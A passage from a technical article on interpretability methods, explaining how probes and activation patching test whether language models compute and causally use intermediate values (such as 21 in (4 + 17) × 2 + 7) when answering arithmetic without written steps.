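# Decodable and causally used intermediate values in math answered without written steps

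## What it means for a model to use an intermediate value

A language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, can answer a math problem with or without written steps. In a direct answer, the result comes right after the problem. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls this mental math. Ordinary models can do it. For example, Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, gets 99.4% of sums of three numbers between 0 and 100 right.

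Someone who works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 on paper finds 21, then 42, then 49. The 21 and the 42 are intermediate values, which a step-by-step solution needs but which appear in neither the problem nor the answer. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing out any steps. The output alone doesn't show whether the model formed a 21 on the way, or whether the 49 depended on it.

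### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, symbols or numbers. Llama-3 has a single token for each number in the sums above, while Qwen and Gemma, two other families of open models, split numbers into digits. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

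Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer can read what earlier layers added. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

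An activation, or state, is the vector at one token after one layer. If every symbol in "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" is one token, a model with 32 layers produces 320 activations before it answers. The intermediate value 21 could be encoded in any activation at "17" or a later token, but not before, because activations at earlier tokens cannot depend on the 17. The model computes its answer from the last layer's activation at "=".

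To look for the 21, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many problems, save the activations **h** at some token and layer, and fit weights **w** and a constant b so that **w** · **h** + b is as close as possible to each problem's intermediate value. (A classifier instead fits one set of weights per candidate value and picks the value with the highest score.) If the probe also works on held-out problems and beats stated baselines, the value is decodable at that token and layer. The probe is a separate program, and fitting it does not change the model.

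### A graph and a test

The step-by-step solution makes a small causal graph, in which each arrow means "helps to determine":

```
 4 ──┐
     + ──► 21 ──┐
17 ──┘          × ──► 42 ──┐
 2 ─────────────┘          + ──► 49
 7 ────────────────────────┘
```

A graph like this predicts how changing one value affects the others. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an intervention as fixing one variable at a chosen value, keeping the inputs the same and computing the other variables by the graph's rules. If the 21 is set to 30, the next value becomes 30 × 2 = 60 and the answer becomes 67. The test of use makes the same change inside the model by finding where the 21 is represented, replacing it with a 30, changing nothing else and letting the run continue. If the model uses the value as the graph describes, its answer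 should become 67.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the logic with a simpler case, a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network follows a graph that computes x + y and then adds z, and that a particular location in the network holds x + y. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). The graph's output under the same swap is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the graph's for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that carries z, then the graph is a correct simplified description of the network.

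The exact number matters because almost any damage to an activation can change an answer. Suppose the 30 comes from a donor problem, (11 + 19) × 5 + 1 = 151. An answer of 67 means the swap moved the 30 and the model applied the base problem's remaining steps to it. An answer of 151 means the swap carried over much more than the intermediate value, perhaps the donor's answer. Some third number suggests that the swap merely damaged the computation.

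If the answer stays at 49, it does not depend on what the swap changed at that place. It may still depend on a 21 somewhere else. Depth matters too: once the model has formed the 42, a change to the 21 comes too late. (In Opus 4.5, a readout of the activations has 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top in that order, at deeper and deeper layers.)

### Reaching 49 without a 21

A model need not follow the graph. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* argues that the natural algorithm for (3 + 4) × 2 has a node for 7, and that a model which does the steps in sequence must store such results somewhere. This is a good reason to look for intermediate values, but a model could use a different algorithm. If it multiplies out the brackets, the running example becomes 8 + 34 + 7, which gives 49 without producing 21. Even plain addition can be done in more than one way. *Combining Causal Models for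 More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) draws separate graphs for X + Y + Z in GPT-2 small, an early and small model, in which the network either adds one of the three pairs first or adds all three numbers at once.

Instead of storing 21, then, a model could bring all the inputs together late and combine them there. Mamidanna and colleagues tested how late Llama-3-8B can do this. For the first 15 of 32 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many problems that share that token, so the activation kept information about its own number but not about the others. They let the last token receive information from the other tokens only in the next two layers, and allowed no other transfer between tokens. With these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solves.

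So no earlier token needs to hold A + B. A + B could still exist at the last token, which has fifteen more layers in which it could add two of the numbers first and then the third. The result is also narrow, since the same stripped-down model kept only 0.5% of the full model's correct answers on addition problems about people and cookies, and 0.1% on lines of Python code.

The other rival explanation is memory. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) suggests that models often answer simple problems from associations built up by repeated exposure. There are too many whole problems to memorize (A + B + C with numbers up to 100 already gives about a million), but patterns that cover parts of a problem may be enough. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which single neurons respond to certain input patterns and make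 certain answers more likely. Its evidence comes from problems with two numbers. In the running example, one such rule could use only the last digits: 4 and 7 give 1, doubling gives 2, and adding 7 gives 9. Another could put the answer near 50. Together they would give 49 without either rule representing the intermediate value 21.

Training seems to determine which method a model uses, at least in small models. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. When the training problems always listed the steps in the order they are calculated, the model solved all held-out problems of up to five steps and 99% of those with six, one step more than it had seen in training. It seemed to store the result of each step. When the researchers altered the early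 numbers but kept the second result the same, swapping in the activations from the altered problem after that step had little effect.

When trained on shuffled steps, the same network got only about 40% of five-step problems right. It solved 92% of the ordered five-step problems in which no variable was subtracted, but 3% of those with four subtractions of the form b = 3 − a. We would expect this if the model strings the numbers together as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without ever working out a, which gives the right result as long as no variable is subtracted.

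### Four claims that people run together

"The model has the 21" can mean that an activation contains the information, that a probe can read it, that the model computed 21 as a separate quantity, or that the answer depends on it. Each of these claims can be true when the next one is false.

Presence is a weak requirement, because any activation that encodes the 4 and the 17, in whatever form, also determines their sum. A probe may still fail to decode the sum, because it has to find the right directions from a limited set of examples. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows how large the gap between presence and decodability can be, even for a digit that appears in the question. Ten copies of a question that differ only in that digit produce clearly different states at the last token, so the information is present. Yet a probe given one question at a time identifies the digit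 at most 52% of the time after 45,000 training questions, compared with 10% for guessing, and its accuracy is far lower with fewer training questions.

A probe can also read out a value that the model never computed. Suppose an activation holds only copies of the two inputs along separate directions, **h** = 4**u** + 17**v**. A probe with weights chosen so that **w** · **u** = 1 and **w** · **v** = 1 returns 4 + 17 = 21, but the probe did the addition. This is a real concern because Shalev Merin found that every token he varied left a trace at the last token, including an irrelevant number and a colour word. Copies of the inputs are less help to a probe reading out the 42, because a product is not a weighted sum of its factors.

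A model can compute a value without using it to produce its answer. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers could read "Spanish" from the activations whatever the task was, and they replaced it with "French". After the change, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Continuing the passage surely requires information about the language in some sense, but the model does not get it from the representation that the researchers changed.

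Whether a model uses a decodable intermediate value depends on where the value is decoded as well as on the task. When Qwen2.5-7B completes "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", a probe can decode the unwritten country at the last token with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Shalev Merin reports that replacing the entire state at that token does not change the answer, although the answer does depend on the country at an earlier point.

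### Where the distinction comes from

Language researchers met this problem when they looked for grammar in neural networks. From about 2015 they trained probes to read properties such as part of speech or verb tense from a network's states, and they often took success as evidence of how the network did its task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that work and the criticism of it, some of which concerned the probe itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on random labels and found that flexible, nonlinear ones could memorise those too, so they proposed counting only how much more accurate a probe is on the real labels than on the random ones.

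A sharper critique is that a probe can decode information the network's task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy from one such network, and with 82.9% accuracy from the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

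Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were initialized randomly instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and was again nearly the same whether or not tense could help. In a last experiment, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes detected which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance.

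These networks were older and simpler than today's language models, but the point applies to models of any size. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate it with a toy network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. Probes do not always mislead, however. Belinkov cites one study in which adjusting states along a probe's directions improved a model's grammar, and another in which erasing properties that probes could read well often did little harm. He concludes that a probe shows what information can be extracted from a model, and that testing whether the model uses it calls for an intervention.

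### What a correct answer leaves open

Tests of mathematical ability count correct answers, so they can't distinguish between a model that stores the intermediate value 21, one that combines the numbers late, and one that remembers a pattern. Similarly, Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that high accuracy on a grammar test does not establish the competence being tested unless the test rules out shallow shortcuts.

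Lin and colleagues gave large models three-step problems and asked for direct answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, got nearly all of them right when no variable was subtracted and about 30% right when two were. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on three-step problems with two of them. Tests using only problems without these subtractions would have made it look reliable at multi-step calculation. The drop suggests that GPT-4o uses a shortcut like the small network's, particularly since the network trained on ordered steps lost little accuracy on the same kind of subtraction. This is an inference from accuracy, because GPT-4o is closed and nobody outside OpenAI could change its activations to check.

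Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. A model can compute the 21 and the 42 correctly, then add the 7 incorrectly and write 48.

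## Reading the value: what a probe's success or failure shows

If a model answers 48 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, researchers can look for the 21 and the 42 in its activations to find out where it went wrong. They choose which activations to read, split the problems into training and test sets, fit a probe, and compare its score with baselines. A bad choice at any step can make a value seem present when it is absent, or the reverse.

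### Choosing activations and splitting the data

A probe reads one quantity from the activation at one token and layer, so a full search takes many probes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) covers n + 9 token positions, four depths and 2n quantities for a problem with n inputs, or 288 probes when n is 3. The best of 288 scores will look good partly by luck, so researchers should pick the token and layer on one set of problems and report the score on another.

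Many studies probe only the last token before the answer, since whatever the answer depends on has to reach that token in some form. But the intermediate value itself may not reach it, because the model could do the first steps at earlier tokens and pass on only their result.

The split between training and test problems matters because probes can memorise. Suppose the training set contains (4 + 17) × 3 + 1 and the test set contains (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. A probe that detects the pair 4 and 17 can output the memorised value 21, even if nothing in the activation represents a sum. To prevent this, no pair in the test set should occur in the training set. A random split rarely achieves that when the numbers are small. With values from 0 to 19 there are 400 pairs, so 1,600 training problems contain each pair about four times on average.

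Wording raises a similar problem. When every question has the form "What is 247 plus 580?", only the numbers change, and a probe's accuracy can depend on the rest of the activation staying the same. Shalev Merin found that an ordinary probe then reads both numbers at the last token with 96–100% accuracy. Real word problems vary much more, so a probe meant to work on new problems needs to be tested on templates that were not in its training data.

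### What to compare the score with

The simplest baseline is always guessing the most common value. As a sanity check, Shalev Merin had a probe read the last digit of the largest number in each word problem. It scored 40.8%, exactly the same as always guessing the most common digit. Comparing that score with the 10% expected from ten equally common digits would make the probe look good.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each English word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could only succeed by identifying the word and remembering its label. They called this test a control task, and they called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer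 of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real ones. An equivalent test for arithmetic would give every pair of numbers, such as 4 and 17, a random number in place of its sum.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses this measure, defining decodability as selectivity on held-out data. A control can also target one shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from states at many positions. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled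 the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate, and retrained the probes. All 50 probes in their main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make an unnatural task, best solved by memorising the known words and guessing the most frequent label for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained network with a random one. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and a layer can have low selectivity merely because words are easy to identify in it.

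*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) avoids the first objection by using a baseline whose labels are as regular as the real ones. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed it for the robot's state partway through a program. For the baseline, they worked out what state the robot would have been in if the commands had meant something else (if "turn right" had meant "turn left", for example) and trained the same probe on those states.

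A probe with one hidden layer was less accurate on states after six to ten commands, which the model had seen as end states in training, than on states after fewer or more commands (about 48% versus 52%). But it beat the baseline by more on the first group, by 12 points versus 4. This comparison works only if the altered rules change the labels enough. When the researchers only exchanged left and right, the new states were mostly mirror images of the real ones, and the margin fell to about zero.

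Two more baselines are easy to run in arithmetic. The first fits the probe to an untrained network to show how much it can decode from random layers, which already mix the inputs. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found some intermediate values nearly as decodable before training as after it. The second baseline, which is essential for sums, fits the probe directly to the input numbers, without a network.

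### Why sums are a hard case

An activation that holds only copies of two inputs, like the 4**u** + 17**v** described earlier, has the general form

**h** = a**u** + b**v**

If **u** and **v** are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles), then **u** · **h** = a and **v** · **h** = b, so a probe with the weights **u** + **v** reads a + b perfectly. Holding out pairs does not help, because the probe is right even for pairs it has never seen. The right angles are not essential, since suitable weights exist whenever **u** and **v** lie along different lines. A classifier has the same problem. It can give each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is linear in **h** and always highest at s = a + b.

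A control task does not detect this problem. A linear probe cannot learn a random label for each pair from these two copies, so it scores near chance on the random labels and its selectivity is almost perfect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is too strong for a sum, because the probe can do the addition itself. A probe that receives a and b directly also returns a + b every time, so this raw-input baseline shows that the model's activation adds nothing.

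The weights **u** − **v** read the difference a − b just as well, and 2**u** + **v** reads 2a + b. An activation made of copies of a and b contains all of these values equally, regardless of which one the problem requires.

Products, which no weighted sum reproduces exactly, are better targets, though less so than they seem. Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. Each has mean m = 10.5 and variance σ² = 33.25. With a = m + x and b = m + y,

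ab = m² + m(x + y) + xy

The middle term is a weighted sum of the inputs and has variance 2m²σ². The last term, which is the part that requires multiplication, has variance σ⁴. A weighted sum therefore explains 2m² / (2m² + σ²) = 220.5 / 253.75, or 87%, of the variance of the product. A regression probe that explains 87% of the variance of a product like this is no evidence that the model multiplied.

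Remainders are a stricter test. One example is the last digit of a + b, where a and b are random digits. Knowing only a or only b leaves all ten last digits equally likely, so a linear probe fitted to separate copies of a and b can do no better than chance. If a probe reads the last digit well from an activation, something has combined a and b.

### A digit that is present and hard to read

Shalev Merin's study of a copied digit shows how often probes miss such copies. It tests four models on grade-school word problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B are ordinary language models, while Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B run the same layers up to four times. The prompts come from 77 questions and form 137 sets of ten versions, which differ only in the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs.

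A standard probe reads the last-token activation of one prompt and must work on templates it wasn't trained on. The minimal-pair probe does the same after subtracting the average activation of the ten copies, which removes everything they have in common. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
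| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97% | 15–23% | 36% (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 72–92%, average 79% | 14–17% | 31% (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75–98%, average 88% | 12–14% | 19% (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58–99%, average 85% | 13–27% | 52% (45,249 questions) |

The ranges cover different depths in each model. The 52% comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer tested in that model got above 29%. Adding training questions had almost stopped helping on the original kind of question, where the last doubling of the training set added less than one point. It added 1.4 to 1.8 points on questions from the source of most of the extra training data, so a training set closer to the test questions might do better.

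The digit is hard to read because it changes the activations only slightly, and along the same directions in which they vary most from question to question. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies is only 5–7% of the spread between questions. A larger change is easier to read. When Shalev Merin replaced the digit with random words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard probe identified the word 24–74% of the time, compared with 12–14% for the digit.

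Probes can read traces of irrelevant words and numbers just as well. Shalev Merin added a sentence about a nearby park with 43 benches and varied either the number or a colour word. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number with 96–100% accuracy and the colour with 99–100%. A probe trained only on numbers needed to solve the problem also read the irrelevant number, with 78–97% accuracy, so the model appears to copy needed and irrelevant numbers similarly. But changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of cases.

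The minimal-pair probe can't read a digit from a new prompt on its own, because it needs the other versions of the question first. But its success shows that a standard probe's failure on varied word problems is weak evidence that a value is absent.

Probes also fail when they assume the wrong format. On three-digit sums in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly at layers where other probes recovered the model's output with high accuracy. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports that a circular probe, which places the ten digits around a circle and reads off an angle, failed on result digits. Its researchers attribute the failure to the model storing those digits in some other format. They reason that the information must be there because the models solve the task more accurately than the probe reads it.

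*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general rule that two activations must differ if a probe gives different outputs for them. They may also differ when the outputs are the same, unless the probe preserves all the information in the activations. A linear probe that reduces thousands of numbers to one score preserves very little of it.

### A failed probe taken as absence

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct problems such as E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1, and told it to give the value of A directly. The values from 0 to 19 were equally common, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Yu trained linear probes for each number of steps and each layer, using the last token's activations from 1,600 problems, and tested them on 400 others.

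The first value and the answer were readable in the later layers. When there was more than one value between them, those values were hardly readable, although the model answered 83.2% of four-step problems and 65.2% of five-step problems correctly (Yu counts E = 8 as a step). Yu concluded that the model hardly calculates the intermediate values, and suggested that it guesses the answer from experience.

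A second model, a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained to work without its written steps, showed the opposite pattern. The values became readable one after another at successively deeper layers, and on five-step problems the last two had not become readable by the final layer. The model was also much less accurate, solving 31.9% of four-step problems and 4.8% of five-step problems. Yu took the sequence as evidence of real step-by-step calculation. It is better evidence than a single successful probe, but each value in these problems is a running total of the numbers so far. If copies of those numbers, with their signs, reached the last token one by one, the totals could become readable in the same order without the model calculating them.

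The first value is an input, so reading it shows only that the model copied it and that these probes could read a copy. Yu's problems differ only in their numbers, like the plain additions in Shalev Merin's study, so the difficulty of reading one digit across varied questions does not explain why the probes did not find the middle values. Recurring pairs of numbers don't explain it either, since they would only have helped the probes.

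A linear probe's failure to read a value at the last token doesn't show that the model didn't compute it. The model could have worked out D and C at the tokens in their equations, as the small network that Lin and colleagues trained on ordered steps seems to have done. It could also have stored them in a format that a linear probe can't read. To save computing time, Yu ran the model at reduced precision and averaged the activations of neighbouring layers, which may have hidden a weak signal.

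The conclusion may still be right. In Yu's problems the variable always comes first in a subtraction, as in E − 5, so the answer is just a sum of signed numbers, here 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. The shortcut found by Lin and colleagues can solve such problems without intermediate values. But when Yu reversed the order of the equations, accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%, which fits the shortcut poorly because a sum of signed numbers is the same in any order. The failed probe doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut or computed intermediate values.

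### Ruling out copies

If copies of the inputs can make a value readable, a probe's score on an activation has to beat what the copies alone would give. Subtracting one score from the other is not quite enough. An activation might hold exactly the information that the inputs lack and still score lower than they do. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. If B is the baseline and **h** the activation, they compute

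performance of a probe on [B, **h**] − performance of a probe on [B, **0**]

where the zeros in the second probe fill the place of the activation. The activation then earns credit only for what it adds. The change affected their results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the deeper layers. With the conditional version, only the part that the word itself gives away fades, and the rest lasts much longer.

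Shalev Merin adapts the idea to arithmetic with the copy ceiling, which is the accuracy of a linear probe given only one-hot codes of the input digits. A one-hot code is a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the digit's place and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the model's activation is f(a) + g(b), where f and g are any codes for the two digits. A linear probe with weights **w** computes **w** · f(a) + **w** · g(b), the sum of a number that depends only on a and a number that depends only on b. A linear probe on the one-hot codes can produce any such sum. So if the activation holds only separate copies of the digits, a linear probe on it cannot beat the ceiling, however the model codes those copies.

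For plain additions in Ouro-1.4B, the ceiling for the last digit of the sum is 10%, the same as guessing. The minimal-pair probe reads that digit from the last token before the answer with 71% accuracy, so the model has combined the two numbers.

The ceiling has to include everything that could reveal the value. In the running example, an activation late in the network may already hold the answer, 49. Since 49 − 7 = 42, a probe can read the 42 from the answer and a copy of the 7, even if the model got to 49 by another route. Shalev Merin recommends adding both the answer, where it determines the token in question, and the carry to the baseline.

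Beating the ceiling still does not show that the model formed the sum. Layers of a network mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, and a generic mixture makes many combinations readable at once. In a second set of plain additions, the probe read a + b 37 points above its ceiling and a − b 46 points above, although no question asked for a difference. (These scores are for remainders after division by 5. The last digits of a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even, so a probe could get part of one from the other. Division by 5 removes that overlap.)

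### Changing the operation

Shalev Merin's second test checks whether the readable combination changes with the problem. It uses pairs of word problems that have the same names and numbers but differ in one phrase. The first step is a + b in the version where a friend "gave her" some stickers, and a − b in the version where the friend took them. If the model computes the first step, a + b should be easier to read in the first version and a − b in the second. A generic mixture of a and b should not change in this way. Jin and Rinard's baseline is similar, but they changed only the labels, while this test also changes the text.

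Let D₊ be the lead of a + b over a − b in the plus problems, and D₋ the lead of a − b over a + b in the minus problems. The test statistic is their average, I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2. Averaging cancels any fixed bias in the activations toward sums or differences. A fixed bias toward differences, for example, lowers D₊ and raises D₋ by the same amount.

The first version of the test measured these leads in accuracy above the copy ceiling, and it failed its positive control. The control used two-step equations devised by Kudo and colleagues, which Qwen2.5-7B solves by writing the first result, b, and then the answer. The model writes b correctly 91% of the time, so the activation one token before b should certainly contain it. At that token, the probe read combinations of the operands with accuracy 25 points above the ceiling, but the statistic *I* was only 0.017, below the 0.05 the test required.

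This happened because the probe could read practically any function of the two digits. Shalev Merin made up four random functions that each assign an arbitrary value to every pair of digits. The probe read all four, as well as the sum and the difference, with 99–100% accuracy. The activation evidently identifies each pair of digits, and the same pairs occur in the training and test problems, so the probe can learn any table from pairs to values. When the right and wrong operations both score close to 100%, neither can score much higher than the other.

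The second version compares how much of the activation goes with each value. Even if a probe reads the sum and an arbitrary function equally well, the sum may account for a large part of how the activations vary and the arbitrary function for almost none. The procedure starts with activations from problems that share everything except their numbers:

1. Subtract the average activation of each such group.
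2. Use regression to remove whatever the separate copies of the inputs can predict, and also the answer where it would give the value away.
3. Average what remains over all problems with the same value of a + b, then do the same for a − b.
4. On held-out groups, measure the share of the remaining variance that each set of averages explains.

D₊, D₋ and I are then differences between shares of variance. Passing requires that D₊ and D₋ both be positive, and that I be reliably above zero and at least 30% of N, the average share explained by the combination that the problem needs. Shalev Merin set the 30% threshold using 420 artificial data sets that contained copies and generic mixtures of the inputs but did not encode the value itself. The highest ratio of I to N among them was 0.19, and the threshold is 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30.

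This version passed two new controls, with a ratio of 0.65 just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answer to a two-step equation and 0.48 just before Mistral-7B wrote the first result. None of 420 new artificial data sets passed. A control with Qwen2.5-1.5B did not count, because the model solved only 78% of the problems and the plan required 80%. Shalev Merin chose Mistral as a replacement after seeing the other results, which slightly weakens the validation, although the formula and the passing threshold were already fixed.

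A value that fails the test may still be present. The result was unclear three tokens before the models wrote b and at earlier tokens, where the activations favoured the difference in both plus and minus problems. A value can also pass the test at a position where the model doesn't use it. Shalev Merin trained five small networks from scratch that work out a value early in the prompt, never write it, and use it eight tokens later. Interventions showed that the answer depends on the value at one particular token. The value passed the test at that token, but also at every other position scored, including filler tokens where changing it had no effect on the answer.

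A separate decoder confirmed most of these detections, reading the value at the filler tokens with 90–100% accuracy in four of the five networks and about 64% in the fifth. No position passed the test in comparison networks whose task never needed the value. One of 270 artificial data sets did pass, with a signal about fifty times weaker than any in the trained networks. The network carries the value to positions where nothing reads it, and a test that only observes activations cannot distinguish those positions from the one where the network uses it.

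## Replacing whole activations with those from another problem

Researchers have to change activations to find out which ones the answer depends on. The simplest way is activation patching, which replaces a whole activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run. Some papers call this causal tracing or an interchange intervention.

### The procedure

1. Choose a base and a donor problem with the same wording and the same number of tokens, so that every token in one has a counterpart in the other. Keep only pairs in which the model answers both problems correctly.
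2. Run the model on the donor problem and store the activation at every token after every layer.
3. Choose the positions and layers to patch.
4. Run the model on the base problem. At each chosen layer, overwrite the activation at each chosen position with the stored one.
5. Let the run continue, and record the answer and the probabilities of any other answers of interest.
6. Repeat this for many pairs.

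The inserted state can affect deeper layers at its own token and, through attention, at later tokens. All other activations still come from the base problem.

Some patches work for trivial reasons. Overwriting the activation at the "17" very early in the network has much the same effect as typing a different number. Overwriting the last token's activation after the last layer always gives the start of the donor's answer, because the model computes its next token from that activation alone. Overwriting every token's activation after any one layer does the same, because deeper layers then receive no information from the base problem. The informative patches are at intermediate layers and replace the activations of only some tokens.

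A sweep patches one token and one layer at a time to map where the answer changes. The running example has ten tokens and 32 layers, so a sweep takes 320 patched runs per pair. Shalev Merin ran a coarser sweep on Qwen2.5-7B with the question about the capital of a city's country. Patching the city's last token after layers 4 to 12 changed the answer to the donor country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The rate fell to 58% after layer 20 and to zero after layer 24. Patching the last token of the prompt had almost no effect through layer 20 and changed the answer every time after layer 24. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift from an early word to the final token in sentences such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the".

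A sweep can miss a value that the model stores in two places, since each patch leaves one copy intact. It can also miss a value that later tokens have already read at a shallower layer. To block these routes, researchers patch several positions at once, after every layer. If the answer still stays the same, the model doesn't need those tokens to carry anything that differs between the two problems. (A narrower version replaces only the keys and values that one attention route carries.)

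Patching several layers or tokens together measures the effect of the whole group. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching the layers separately. They recommend trying single layers before groups.

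They also compared two ways to make the runs differ: adding random noise to the input, and swapping a word or phrase for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Noise can disrupt the model's normal processing. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". These heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on Mary, but after the researchers added noise to the second "John", they put 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. Using a second real problem avoids this disruption, which is why arithmetic studies usually take the replacement activations from real problems.

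### How to score the result

The most direct score is the share of pairs in which the patched run gives the predicted answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this interchange intervention accuracy, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study arithmetic in Llama. This accuracy can reveal that a hypothesis about a network is wrong even when the network makes no mistakes. In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure*, a small network answers all four possible inputs correctly, but only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%) give the output that the proposed graph predicts.

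The predicted answer for each pair has to differ from the base answer, because otherwise a patch with no effect would pass the test. If all answers are single digits, a patch that only scrambles the output will still produce the predicted digit about one time in ten.

A more sensitive score is the change in the log-probability of the predicted answer:

Δ = log P(predicted answer, patched run) − log P(predicted answer, base run)

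If a patch raises the probability of 67 from 0.0001 to 0.01, Δ is 4.6 (in natural logarithms), although the model almost certainly still answers 49. So a large Δ can reveal a weak effect, but it does not show that the value determines the answer. Δ also needs a comparison, because a patch might favour some answers whatever the problem. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a study of practical reasoning, set its thresholds in advance. A patch had to shift the model toward the right answer by more than 1 on prompts where a certain constraint applied, and by no more than 1 in either direction on prompts without the constraint.

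Normalised recovery puts the effect on a scale from the base run to the donor run. Let LD be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, where a logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities. Then

R = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD donor − LD base)

R is 0 if the patch leaves LD unchanged and 1 if it brings LD to its value in the donor run. If LD is −6 in the base run, +6 in the donor run and 0 after the patch, R is 0.5. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to raw probabilities, partly because a probability that is already close to zero can't fall much further, which hides components that make an answer less likely.

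R has a more serious problem for intermediate values, because it compares the answers 49 and 151 and leaves out the predicted answer, 67. To test whether the patch carries over the 30, researchers would have to replace 151 with 67 and take the upper reference from (11 + 19) × 2 + 7, which equals 67. An average R of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the patch may have half worked in every pair or fully worked in half of them.

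Whether the answer changed is the weakest criterion. It is better to sort the answers into four groups: the base answer (49), the donor answer (151), the predicted answer (67) and everything else. The last group is worth checking before dismissing it as damage. An answer of 157 suggests that the donor's later intermediate value carried over, since 150 + 7 = 157, and 112 suggests that its multiplier did, since 21 × 5 + 7 = 112.

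### A pair with equal answers

Shalev Merin uses pairs that have different intermediate values but the same answer. For example:

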